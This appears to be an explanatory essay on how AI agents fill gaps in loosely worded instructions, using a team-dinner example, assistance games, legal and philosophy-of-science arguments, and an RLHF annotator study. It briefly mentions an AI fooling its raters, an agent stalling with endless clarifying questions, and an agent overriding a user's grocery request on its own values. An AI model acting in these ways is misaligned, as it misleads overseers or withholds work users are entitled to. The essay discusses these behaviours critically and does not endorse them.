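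An assistant of this kind has no goal apart from the human's. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, contrast assistance games with the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate the AI's responses and the AI learns to produce highly rated ones. That method can reward an AI for fooling its raters, and it discourages clarifying questions, because raters mostly judge one response at a time. In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the human, since its reward depends on what the human really wants. Laidlaw and colleagues hope that developers will eventually train language models this way.

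They tested the idea in the building game Minecraft. A player had to build a particular house, one of more than 10^400 possible structures, and the assistant couldn't see which one. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 27 percent of the house. The player needed about 158 actions, compared with 200 when working alone, and the pair completed about 80 percent of the house instead of 71 percent. Human players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human helper. The assistant once built the walls too high. After the player broke one extra block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the rest.

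An AI can learn a surprising amount about what someone wants without being told. But the assistant also relied on a prior and on a model of how players behave when they want a particular house, neither of which came from the player. It had acquired the prior by practicing on a collection of other people's houses, so it would presumably have been less helpful at first to someone who wanted to build a ship. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant with a poor model of human behavior could perform badly with real people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains why: what a robot can learn from a human's action depends on the human's whole strategy, including what the human would have done if they had wanted something else.

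### The team dinner in numbers

Suppose there are only two kinds of manager. A cost-minded manager would give the $40 restaurant (A) a 10 out of 10 and the $55 restaurant with the vegan menu (B) a 6, while an inclusion-minded manager would give A a 2 and B a 9.

| Manager | Restaurant A | Restaurant B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-minded | 10 | 6 |
| Inclusion-minded | 2 | 9 |

Let p be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that this manager is cost-minded. The expected ratings are:

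- Restaurant A: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p
- Restaurant B: 6p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 3p

A has the higher expected rating only if 2 + 8p is greater than 9 − 3p, so p must be greater than 7/11, or about 0.64.

Suppose two companies sell agents that are identical except for their priors. One starts with p at 0.7 and the other at 0.5. The manager types the same request as before. Both kinds of manager are equally likely to type this, so the request doesn't change either agent's p. The first agent expects a rating of 7.6 for A and 6.9 for B, and books A. The second expects 6.0 for A and 7.5 for B, and books B. Both agents are trying to satisfy the manager, and neither has miscalculated. They book different restaurants only because they started with different assumptions about managers.

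Evidence can lead the two agents to the same choice. Suppose 60 percent of cost-minded managers would add "nothing fancy" to the request, but only 20 percent of inclusion-minded ones would. If this manager adds it, the probability that the manager is cost-minded rises from 0.7 to about 0.88 for the first agent and from 0.5 to 0.75 for the second, so both book A.

If those percentages are right, though, leaving out "nothing fancy" is evidence too. It lowers the first agent's probability to about 0.54, so the agent books B after all. So when a user doesn't mention something, the prior alone determines the agent's choice only if the agent has no reason to think one kind of user would have mentioned it more often than another. Otherwise the choice also depends on the agent's model of how people talk, which this user didn't supply either.

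The agent could ask the manager. If the manager answers truthfully, the agent books A for a cost-minded manager, who rates it 10, and B for an inclusion-minded one, who rates it 9. Before the agent asks, its expected rating is 10p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + p. When p is 0.7, this is 9.7, which is 2.1 points better than booking A without asking. When p is 0.5, it is 9.5, which is 2.0 points better than booking B without asking. Asking therefore helps both agents about equally, even though they would otherwise have booked different restaurants.

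The value of asking peaks at about 2.5 points when p is 7/11, where the agent is torn between the two restaurants, and falls toward zero as the agent becomes sure of either answer. If an interruption costs the manager one point, the agent should ask whenever p is between 0.25 and about 0.86. If it costs three points, the agent should never ask. The agent has to estimate this cost as well, and the dinner raises many possible questions, about the hour, the deposit, the contractor and the wording of the email. Schneier and Raghavan warn that an AI could avoid ever misreading its user by "drowning the user in clarifying questions" and never doing the job. (How often today's agents ask is an empirical matter.)

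### One scale for two possible managers

The 7/11 threshold also depends on the ratings. A cost-minded manager loses 4 points by getting B instead of A, and an inclusion-minded manager loses 7 points by getting A instead of B. The threshold comes from comparing these losses, so it assumes that a point means the same thing for both managers.

Neither manager's preferences guarantee this. If a designer instead gives each manager's preferred restaurant a 10 and the other a 0, the threshold falls to 0.5, and an agent with a prior of 0.6 switches from B to A. If the designer doubles only the inclusion-minded manager's original ratings, the threshold rises to 7/9, or about 0.78, and an agent with a prior of 0.7 switches from A to B. In both cases, the agent's beliefs about the manager and each manager's order of preference stay the same.

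Economists have long argued about how to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. This case is odder because only one of the managers exists, so nobody can observe both and see who minds more. The designer could measure everything in money and ask how much each kind of manager would pay to avoid the wrong restaurant. But a manager with a large budget would pay more than one with a small budget who minded just as much, so using money is also a choice about how to compare them. In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues could add one point for every correct block and subtract one for every wrong block, whatever the house, but even that treats a misplaced roof tile as exactly as bad as a misplaced front door.

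A designer could avoid the prior by telling the agent to choose the option with the best worst case. The agent would then always book B, because B's lowest rating is 6 and A's is 2. But the manager didn't ask for that much caution, and a cost-minded manager would be worse off every time.

### The smoker who is trying to quit

The standard assistance game assumes that θ exists and that the human knows it. A commenter on Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* questioned this with the example of someone who repeatedly tries and fails to quit smoking. On one reading, this person doesn't want to smoke, and every cigarette is a mistake. On another, they do want to smoke, and the attempts to quit are mistakes or are for other people's benefit. The commenter argued that no AI could satisfy every reading of a person's wishes, because some readings conflict.

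Suppose this person tells an agent to reorder the usual groceries, and the usual order includes cigarettes. More information about the person's habits may not help. The agent already has information about the purchases and the attempts to quit, but no way to decide which shows what the person wants.

One reply is that the agent can get to know the individual better. The smoker may have said in a calm moment, "Don't buy me cigarettes, even if I ask." That would be strong evidence, and many apparent conflicts probably do arise because the agent knows too little. People's wishes also change, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows for this by letting the human's preferences differ from one round to the next. That could describe someone who wants cigarettes on Friday but not on Monday. An agent that orders on Sunday for the whole week still has to decide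 which day's preference to serve.

Another reply is that the agent can check with the user. Herd conceded in the same discussion that doing exactly what people mean would require a perfect understanding of their values. But he argued that instruction-following is still much more tolerant of mistakes than value alignment, because people can explain themselves as much as they like and the AI can ask for clarification as often as it needs to. However, the smoker may say yes to cigarettes on Friday night and no on Monday morning, so the agent's choice of when to ask may determine the answer.

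The agent can also accept correction. If the smoker deletes the cigarettes from the order, the agent can learn from that, as the Minecraft assistant learned from one broken block. This works well when mistakes are visible and easy to undo. But the team's deposit is nonrefundable, and some mistakes go unnoticed. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the assistant learns how good its own action was but not how good the alternatives would have been. Similarly, a manager who is fairly happy with restaurant A may never find out that B would have been better, and so may never correct the agent.

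Agency law more firmly ties an agent's choices to the principal's wishes. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement*, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that a legal agent is an extension of the principal, while some other fiduciaries are substitutes who decide what is in a person's best interests. A legal agent has to interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes, so a human agent told to "buy cigarettes" should buy them. Herd's employee, who doesn't arrange the vacation, follows much the same rule.

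The rule is good for most adults and most purchases because it protects people from assistants who think they know best. But it puts a person's present wishes ahead of their long-term plans, and someone trying to quit smoking might want the opposite. The law applies the rule to principals in general, so it doesn't come from this smoker's own wishes, which conflict on this point. It also gives less guidance on a request for "the usual groceries" than on an explicit request for cigarettes.

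### Whether an accurate prior is a value or a belief

Suppose a developer surveys the managers who use its agent and finds that 70 percent are cost-minded. The developer sets the agent's prior probability that a manager is cost-minded to 0.7, so the agent books the cheaper restaurant whenever a manager gives no sign either way. Someone who saw only the bookings might conclude that the agent values thrift.

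A defender of the intent view would call the prior an accurate belief. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain isn't in favor of rain. A better survey could show that the 0.7 is wrong, but it couldn't settle whether saving money matters more than a colleague's dinner. When the agent books A for an inclusion-minded manager, it is like Christiano's assistant, who bought apples for a boss who preferred oranges.

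This is largely right, and it means that a default doesn't by itself reveal what an agent is trying to achieve. As long as managers say nothing, an agent that aims to save money will make the same bookings as an agent that believes most managers want to save money. Evidence of what a manager wants can tell them apart. If the manager's past messages show that diet always comes first, only the agent with the belief will switch to B.

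Still, a prior has to be accurate about some group of people. Perhaps 70 percent of all managers are cost-minded, but only 40 percent of those with a vegan on the team are. The narrower group is probably the better guide here, and choosing it is mostly a matter of good statistics. But if the manager's religion or nationality also improved the prediction, many people would object to an agent that used it. In choosing whether to use this information, a developer is deciding whether accuracy matters more than something else.

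An accurate prior also doesn't determine how to treat the people it gets wrong. Suppose a thousand managers send the same sentence, 700 of them cost-minded and 300 inclusion-minded. An agent that maximizes each manager's expected rating books A for everyone. The average rating is 7.6, but 300 managers rate their dinner 2. If the agent booked B for everyone, the average would fall to 6.9, but nobody would rate their dinner below 6. A has the higher expected rating for any one manager the agent knows nothing else about. But the developer is setting a policy for all thousand and has to decide whether the higher average is worth 300 bad dinners. The survey can't settle that question, because the 70 percent figure is equally accurate under either policy.

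## The view that filling gaps always takes value judgments

A developer can't learn from a survey of managers how to weigh some people's savings against other people's bad dinners, and some philosophers think the difficulty is general. They argue that nobody can carry out a loosely worded request in an uncertain world without making value judgments, however hard they try to do only what was asked. If these philosophers are right, training an agent to follow instructions may change which value judgments it makes, but it can't stop the agent from making them.

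There are two main arguments that filling gaps always takes value judgments. According to the gap argument, instructions don't settle every choice an agent has to make. According to the error argument, anyone who acts without being certain has to decide which mistakes would be worse.

### The gap argument

1. Every instruction leaves open some choice in which the user has a stake.
2. The agent has to make that choice in order to carry out the instruction.
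3. Nothing in the instruction determines how the agent should make it.
4. So the agent has to make it by a value judgment that the user did not supply.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known defense of something like the first premise. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that rules have an "open texture", meaning they are clear in ordinary cases and unclear at the edges. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers buses, but a dictionary can't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought lawmakers couldn't avoid this because they can't foresee every combination of circumstances, which also leaves their aims partly unformed. The council that banned vehicles wanted a peaceful park, but it never considered how much peace to give up so that children could enjoy toy cars. Whoever decides about the toy car therefore makes the council's aim more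 definite.

A manager who has forgotten that a colleague is vegan is in the council's position, and the agent that books the restaurant makes the manager's aim more definite. A developer could add a general rule, such as "when in doubt, do what the user would most likely want". But Hart pointed out that rules of interpretation are general rules too, so they also need interpreting. With the smoker who is trying to quit, for example, this rule would give the agent little help in deciding what to do.

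Hart's argument assumes an open-ended world. He accepted that lawmakers could provide for everything in advance if the world had a limited number of features and people knew every way they could combine. Some software works in a world nearly that limited. A program that archives files older than ninety days, and keeps the larger file when two share a name, may never face a choice that its instructions leave open. The first premise is therefore false of some instructions, though it is probably true of most errands people would want to give an agent.

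### Dworkin's sergeant

The step from the third premise to the conclusion is weaker. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who spent much of his career arguing with Hart, distinguished several things that people mean by "discretion". Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate them with his sergeant. If a lieutenant orders the sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has to use judgment, as a referee does in deciding which boxer won a fight. Dworkin called this discretion in a weak sense. If the order is to pick any five men, the sergeant has discretion in a strong sense, because the lieutenant has set no standard for the choice. (Dworkin also noted that people use the word for decisions nobody can overturn, such as an umpire's call at second base.)

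Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take the most experienced men on a patrol. The order leaves open whether two years of combat count for more than eight years in a supply depot. The sergeant can fill this gap by judging what the lieutenant needs, without relying on any values beyond the lieutenant's. If the patrol has to cross a minefield, experience with mines matters most, and a sergeant who ignores it has made a mistake by the lieutenant's own standard.

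With "any five", the sergeant can't get the lieutenant's standard wrong. He might spare the men who are exhausted, or leave his friends behind where it is safe, and either choice would express a value that the lieutenant didn't supply. He could also draw names from a hat. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, makes a similar point about scientists: if one of them settles an open question by rolling a die, it is hard to say which values influenced the answer. So strong discretion doesn't guarantee that the choice expresses a particular value. Dworkin thought people could still fault a sergeant who chose carelessly or out of malice, just as a manager who said "anywhere will do" could fault an agent for booking a steakhouse where the vegan can eat only bread.

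The manager in the dinner example didn't say whether the agent should pick the best place for the team or whether anywhere would do. Whether the agent has a standard to apply depends on how much the manager's wider purposes bear on the choice. Hart and Dworkin disagreed about a similar question in law. Hart held that when the rules don't settle a case, a judge has to choose, rather as a legislator would. Dworkin replied that the law also contains principles, which still bind judges in such cases. His example was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

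An agent could look for principles in the same way. The company's handbook may include the principle that everyone should be able to take part in team events, which favors the $55 restaurant with the proper vegan menu, and the principle that managers should keep costs down. Unlike rules, principles have weight, and no formula sets that weight. A judge who follows Dworkin therefore has to make moral judgments about what the law's principles require. A judge who follows Hart also makes value judgments but admits to adding something new, and only this judge is clearly going beyond the values already in the law.

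That difference also limits the gap argument. When an instruction doesn't settle a choice, something else has to, but this could be the user's purposes or the principles of the user's company. The conclusion that filling the gap takes a value judgment follows only if those don't settle the choice either and the agent doesn't choose at random.

### Measuring discretion in training data

The data that developers use to train chatbots gives some evidence of how often principles fail to settle a choice. People choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices, and its scores then guide the chatbot's training. The people choosing often have little guidance. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) defines "alignment discretion" as the latitude that annotators, who may be people or models, have in deciding which response is better or safer.

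Their method starts with a list of principles. For each pair of responses, they ask which one each principle favors. If at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other, there is a consensus, and the annotator has no discretion. If some principles favor one response and some the other, there is a conflict. If no principle favors either response, the principles are indifferent, and the annotator is much like a sergeant who can pick any five men.

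Buyl and colleagues applied this to two sets of comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They used 21 principles from an earlier project, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech", and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which response each principle favored. The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20 percent of pairs. The rest were cases of consensus or indifference.

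When principles conflicted, they counted how often each one beat each of the others, then ranked the principles the way chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. In the HH-RLHF data, no principle won every time, but the human annotators ranked rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty highest. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom, which is unsurprising in data about avoiding harm.

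Disagreement between a model and the human annotators was measured as the share of pairs of principles that the two ranked in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs.

| Annotator | Went against a consensus (HH-RLHF) | Went against a consensus (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Ranked differently from humans (HH-RLHF) | Ranked differently from humans (PKU-SafeRLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
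| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B chatbot, after training with reward models | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward model learned the human ranking fairly well, but the chatbot did not. Before this training, the Llama chatbot had differed from the annotators on 69 percent of pairs in the HH-RLHF data, and the training brought it no closer. The three commercial models' rankings resembled one another more than they resembled the annotators'. Their top priorities were mostly supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views.

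Buyl and colleagues call it "arbitrary" when an annotator goes against a consensus, and compare present practice to a kangaroo court. That seems too harsh on the annotators, who had never seen these 21 principles. Anthropic had largely asked its workers to use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, so those who went against the consensus may have been applying a sensible principle that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o's near-perfect record means little, because GPT-4o was also used to determine what each principle favored. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even judging whether a response is cruel can take discretion. The models' figures also come from asking them which of two responses they preferred, and their preferences may not match how they would respond themselves, let alone act as agents.

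Still, the study supports the premise that principles leave some cases undecided, and it suggests that writing more of them would not solve this. Adding principles reduces cases of indifference but probably creates more conflicts. Making principles narrower reduces the conflicts but leaves more cases that no principle covers. The results give less support to the view that a system must fill the gaps with its own values. The reward model reproduced most of the annotators' ranking, so a system can adopt priorities from people who never wrote them down, though the Llama chatbot is an example of this failing.

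### The error argument

The other argument for necessity comes from the philosophy of science. Many scientists and philosophers have held that moral and political values may influence which questions scientists study, but not which answers they accept. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this was impossible:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
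2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in an ethical sense.
5. So scientists, as part of their job, make value judgments.

Rudner argued that people should demand very strong evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can settle for much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

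The argument also applies to an agent. While arranging the team dinner, the agent finds a two-month-old reservation for eight at another restaurant on the same Thursday. It looks obsolete, and if it is, canceling it will save the company a $100 no-show fee. But the manager may have booked the table for visiting clients, and would pay $900 to avoid leaving them with nowhere to eat.

Let p be the probability that the reservation is obsolete, G the gain from canceling if it is, and L the loss from canceling if it isn't. Compared with leaving the reservation alone, canceling has an expected value of

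pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives p(L + G) > L, so the agent should cancel only if

p > L / (L + G)

L is $900 and G is $100, so the agent needs to be more than 90 percent sure. Only the ratio of L to G affects the threshold. If the clients' dinner were worth $300 to the manager instead of $900, the threshold would be 75 percent.

Suppose two agents have read the same emails, and both conclude that the reservation is 80 percent likely to be obsolete. One treats the loss from a wrong cancellation as nine times the gain from a correct one, and leaves the reservation alone. The other treats it as three times the gain and cancels. They agree about every fact, including the probabilities, and differ only in how they weigh the loss against the gain. The agents who booked different restaurants, by contrast, had different priors and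 so different beliefs about the manager.

The formula also does not specify whose gains and losses count. A restaurant that holds a table for eight people who never arrive loses that table's income for the evening. If the agent counts this loss, G might rise from 1 to 3, and the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.75. The manager has probably never said whether the agent should consider the restaurant's income.

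An agent that cancels a reservation only when it is certain is still making a value judgment. The threshold approaches 1 only as the ratio of L to G grows without limit, so such an agent acts as though no saving could justify the slightest risk of a wrong cancellation, and its user would pay many no-show fees as a result.

### Jeffrey's way out

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied the premise that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that seems, on the evidence, to be free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a veterinarian vaccinating a pet monkey, but not for a doctor vaccinating a child. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe, one of them may get the wrong advice. If the scientist gives them the probability instead, each can weigh the possible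 mistakes in their own case. The value judgments are still necessary, but the scientist doesn't have to make them.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.8, he wrote, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and that hypothesis could be wrong too. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including ones about probabilities. He conceded that his view had serious difficulties, including that it bore no resemblance to ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws and don't attach a probability to them.

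The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's side of the debate half a century later. Her *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007) traces that ideal to the 1930s and 1940s, when philosophers tried to protect the justification of scientific claims from the cultural divisions of the time. One of her main cases concerns dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. If scientists wrongly conclude that dioxins are highly carcinogenic, regulators may shut down useful industries, and if they wrongly conclude the opposite, the public goes on breathing and eating a dangerous substance. Scientists also make debatable choices before they reach a conclusion, such as how to read an ambiguous tissue sample. Douglas argues that even scientists who just state their uncertainty have to judge whether that statement is accurate enough. In her view, treating some remaining doubt as unimportant is a moral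 judgment, because it assumes that nothing terrible will happen if the doubt turns out to be justified.

Betz defends the value-free ideal against her. He thinks it protects democracy by keeping a handful of experts from setting collective goals. He argues that scientists can avoid value judgments by weakening their claims until the evidence clearly supports them. They can report a range instead of a single number, say that something is possible instead of likely, or state a result conditionally, as in "if you are willing to accept this risk of error, then...". His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has formal guidance for expressing uncertainty.

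Critics doubt that advisers can manage this. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a published reply, argues that the panel still has to translate its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), accepts that Rudner's original argument was flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. The same problem arises when an agent writes to a busy manager. If there is an 80 percent chance that the old reservation is obsolete, the agent can truthfully call it "probably obsolete" or "possibly obsolete". The manager will likely tell the agent to cancel if it writes "probably", but might check first if it writes "possibly".

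Even so, Jeffrey and Betz have a fairly good case about scientists. A careful report leaves most of the weighing to the reader, even if its wording has some influence.

### Whether an agent that acts can use it

An agent can sometimes do what Jeffrey recommends. It can tell the manager that the reservation is 80 percent likely to be obsolete and ask whether to cancel it. The manager then weighs the clients against the fee, and the agent is only an adviser for this decision.

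The agent can't do this for everything, however. To book the dinner, it has to accept that a menu it found online is current, that the "Sam" in the calendar is the Sam who doesn't eat meat, and that the payment page is genuine. Each question takes some of the manager's time, and if the agent reported a probability for each of these and waited for a reply, the manager might as well book the dinner without it. Waiting also has consequences that publishing a paper does not. If the restaurant charges the $100 fee for any cancellation after five o'clock, an agent still waiting for a reply at six has let the manager lose that money.

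Jeffrey himself explained why acting is different. Someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake may be 80 percent confident in the ice, he noted, but "one cannot arrange to fall in only part way". An agent likewise has to either cancel a reservation or keep it. The closest it can come to one of Betz's hedged claims is a reversible action. If the restaurant agrees to hold the table for another day, L might fall from 9 to 1, and the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5. Such arrangements make the choice of threshold less important, but the agent still needs one.

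Jeffrey allowed for another solution, in which the scientist makes a separate decision for each case, using the values that apply to that case. This suits an agent better. The manager could tell the agent never to cancel anything unless it is 95 percent sure, and the agent would then act on the manager's view that a wrong cancellation is nineteen times as bad as a missed saving. But the same instruction would cover both a taxi and a wedding venue, which raises the problem of the child and the monkey again. The manager could give a different figure for each kind of booking, though few people would have the patience. Douglas's point also applies, because the agent's estimate may depend on how many old emails it reads, and it has to decide when it has read enough to rely on that estimate.

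### From agents to algorithms in general

Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024) applies these arguments to machine learning. She sets aside biased data and greedy companies and asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no interests of their own could build an algorithm free of values. One of her examples is a program that recognizes human shapes. An accuracy of 75 percent would be merely inconvenient if the program switched on office lights, but the program would need to be nearly perfect if a self-driving car used it to avoid pedestrians. An engineer can't decide how accurate the program must be without considering how its mistakes would affect people.

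Her main case is COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Computer scientists then showed that a score generally can't be equally accurate for two groups and also have the same rates of false alarms and missed cases in both. Somebody therefore has to judge which of these matters most, and that question can't be settled by collecting more data.

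A defender of COMPAS can borrow Jeffrey's reply and say that the program only reports a score, which the judge is free to interpret. Johnson takes this reply seriously, and suggests that a computer may come closer than a human scientist to assigning probabilities without accepting any hypothesis. But she cites evidence that the scores do influence judges. She also notes that most machine-learning programs do more than report probabilities, because people use them to automate decisions. Restricting them to reports would keep them neutral but remove most of their usefulness. This is even more true of AI agents, since people use them largely to avoid making every decision themselves.

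On this view, treating all mistakes alike is also a value judgment. The Prindle Institute (2021), summarizing work by the philosopher Koray Karaca, describes two ways to train a system. Cost-sensitive training gives some errors more weight than others, and the developer has to choose the weights. Cost-insensitive training gives every error the same weight. In the reservation example, equal weights would mean that L equals G, so the agent would cancel whenever it was more than 50 percent sure, a threshold that few managers with clients in town would consider neutral.

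In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), Sterkenburg thinks Johnson sometimes moves too quickly from the fact that data never settle a conclusion to the claim that moral or political values must fill the gap. Engineers often choose one method over another because there are good reasons to expect it to predict more accurately. But he agrees that engineers inevitably make value judgments when they build a working system. He describes these judgments as the engineers' choices and doubts that it means much to speak of an algorithm's own choices.

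### Some values or the system's own

The error argument is the stronger of the two. An agent that draws on the user's purposes may find that they settle every gap in an errand, but it can hardly avoid acting on something uncertain. Whenever the outcome matters to someone, the agent treats one mistake as more acceptable than another, whether it acts or not. Its choice therefore involves some weighting of mistakes, and weighting harms to people is a value judgment in any ordinary sense.

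But the formula works the same way wherever L and G come from. The agent applies the values of whoever sets them, whether that is the manager or an engineer. In a language model, nobody may have set them. Suppose tests show that an agent cancels reservations when it is 80 percent sure but not when it is 70 percent sure. It is acting as though a wrong cancellation were between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as a missed saving, even if nobody at the company that built it considered the question. One could call that ratio the system's own, meaning that it describes a stable tendency in the system's choices. Neither argument shows that the system must be committed to the ratio, or that the ratio couldn't have come from the user.

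The case for necessity is strongest when the two arguments are combined. An instruction about how to weigh mistakes, like any other instruction, won't cover every case. In a case it doesn't cover, the agent can estimate, rightly or wrongly, how the manager would weigh a particular mistake. But if the manager has never thought about what an empty table costs a restaurant, there may be no answer to estimate. The agent can ask the manager to decide, if there is time and the manager is willing to form a view. Otherwise it will act on a weighting that the manager didn't supply.

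## The view that developers should choose the gap-filling values openly

Some people think that if an agent will sometimes act on a weighting its user didn't supply, AI developers should choose that weighting beforehand and publish it. They agree that values enter through an agent's discretion, and they see nothing wrong with this as long as the values are good and public. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, starts from the similar premise that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address".

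### Character in every agent

In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that this choice deserves far more attention than it gets. They work at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to very powerful AI. By "character" they mean "a set of stable behavioural dispositions" that shapes, among other things, how an agent handles ethically significant situations involving choice, ambiguity or conflicting considerations. By this definition, an AI's character need not resemble a person's, and even an AI that rigidly follows fixed rules has one. The definition also covers whatever surrounds the trained model, such as a developer's standing instructions or a filter on its outputs.

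By this definition, an agent trained only to follow instructions has a character, and so it has values of its own if that phrase means stable tendencies in choice. The definition doesn't imply that the agent is committed to anything, but MacAskill and Davidson's argument requires only that developers can choose among characters and that the choice makes a difference.

They argue that it makes a difference because human instruction will "constrain but not wholly determine AI behaviour". People who hand over a task often aren't sure what they want and find out as they go. Their example is someone who asks an AI whom to vote for. This person may have only weak views about the candidates and about how to think the question through, so they would be happy with many kinds of answer. An AI could compare the candidates' records, ask which issues matter most to the person, or argue against the way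 they are leaning.

Guessing this user's preference more accurately wouldn't help much, because the user hasn't fully formed one. Like the lieutenant who asks for any five men, the user would have little reason to complain about any of these answers. But MacAskill and Davidson are concerned about the total effect over hundreds of millions of conversations. If 20 million people asked, and one style of answer changed one vote in a hundred, it would change 200,000 votes.

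In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill said a handful of AI companies were deciding the nature of this discretion. The host, Rob Wiblin, added that a handful of people inside those companies might be deciding it.

MacAskill also doubts that developers can avoid the choice by building an AI with no goals beyond its instructions. Language models learn from text by people who had goals, so such an AI might pick up a goal that nobody selected. It might also come to resemble people who obey any order, whom he compares to psychopaths. But he takes seriously the argument that an AI without goals would be safer because it would have no reason to seek power, and because its developers would know at once that something had gone wrong if it started manipulating people. If they had trained it to have social aims, they might wonder whether their training had caused the behavior. He considers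 it an open empirical question which kind of AI is safer.

### Whether character survives competition and instructions

MacAskill and Davidson take most seriously the objection that an AI's character will hardly matter. Competition may force companies to build whatever customers and governments want. Users' instructions will also limit how an AI expresses its character, especially in tasks with a correct answer that people can check. Determined users can get around the AI's character by splitting up a task or retraining the model. For example, when an AI company divides its computing power between safety research and making its models more capable, an AI adviser might nudge the decision. But people will make it, and market pressure and the leaders' priorities will matter far more.

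MacAskill and Davidson accept that these forces considerably narrow the range of possible characters. But they point out that companies with very different cultures succeed, and that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. Markets also put little pressure on behavior that users don't much care about, or on behavior in rare events such as constitutional crises. Early choices may last because they shape what the public expects. People used to AIs with ethical commitments might be horrified by one that helps with wrongdoing, while people used to AIs as extensions of their own will might expect help with anything legal.

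The team dinner illustrates both the objection and the answer. A manager will see the price on an expense report and may switch products if the agent overspends, but may never hear that the vegan colleague ate only a side dish. Competition could therefore push agents toward the $40 restaurant without anyone deciding that thrift matters more. A developer could easily resist that pressure by having the agent add a sentence to its confirmation message, telling the manager that a cheaper restaurant was available but had almost nothing for the vegan.

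### Barak's judge

Developers who give an agent values also have to decide when it may use them. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak imagined AIs that aim only to obey, but he took a more moderate position in an online discussion of AI alignment. He wants models to care about humans and also defer to them, and to argue from principles such as love of humanity only when their instructions, or the intent behind them, are incomplete or ambiguous.

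Barak compares such a model to a judge. A judge applies the law when it is clear, but has to draw on moral intuitions when it is unclear, conflicts with another law or was written without the case in mind. A conservative and a liberal judge may then reach different but reasonable results. Barak thinks an AI should pick one of the reasonable solutions but never defy a clear instruction for the sake of a higher cause, as people do in civil disobedience. He is glad that people sometimes do this, and suggests that certain jobs should stay with humans for that reason.

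By this standard, the agent may use its moral intuitions to choose a restaurant, and either choice would probably count as reasonable. The smoker who is trying to quit is a harder case, because "the usual groceries" might be ambiguous enough to let the agent leave out the cigarettes. The agent must decide whether an instruction is clear before it knows whether it may use its own values, and an agent inclined to use them could find ambiguity almost anywhere.

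Another participant in the discussion wanted those values to play a larger part, arguing that some wishes are harder to put into words than others. It is easy to tell an AI to make money and hard to tell it to make life meaningful, so an AI that followed only stated wishes would neglect the ones that are hard to state. Similarly, a manager can state a budget in two words but may struggle to explain how everyone should feel at the table. This is a good reason to look beyond the literal request, although an AI might do that by trying to understand the manager better, without bringing in its own values.

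### Millidge's case for a public constitution

AI researcher Beren Millidge is more worried about the people who give the orders. In a 2025 essay, he granted that obedient AI would reduce the alignment problem to getting people to behave well, which societies have experience with. But laws and customs restrain people mainly because no wrongdoer is stronger than everyone else combined. A small group with an obedient and far more powerful AI could escape that restraint. Millidge also thinks the people who rise to the top of AI companies and governments are likely to be unusually ambitious and good at hiding it.

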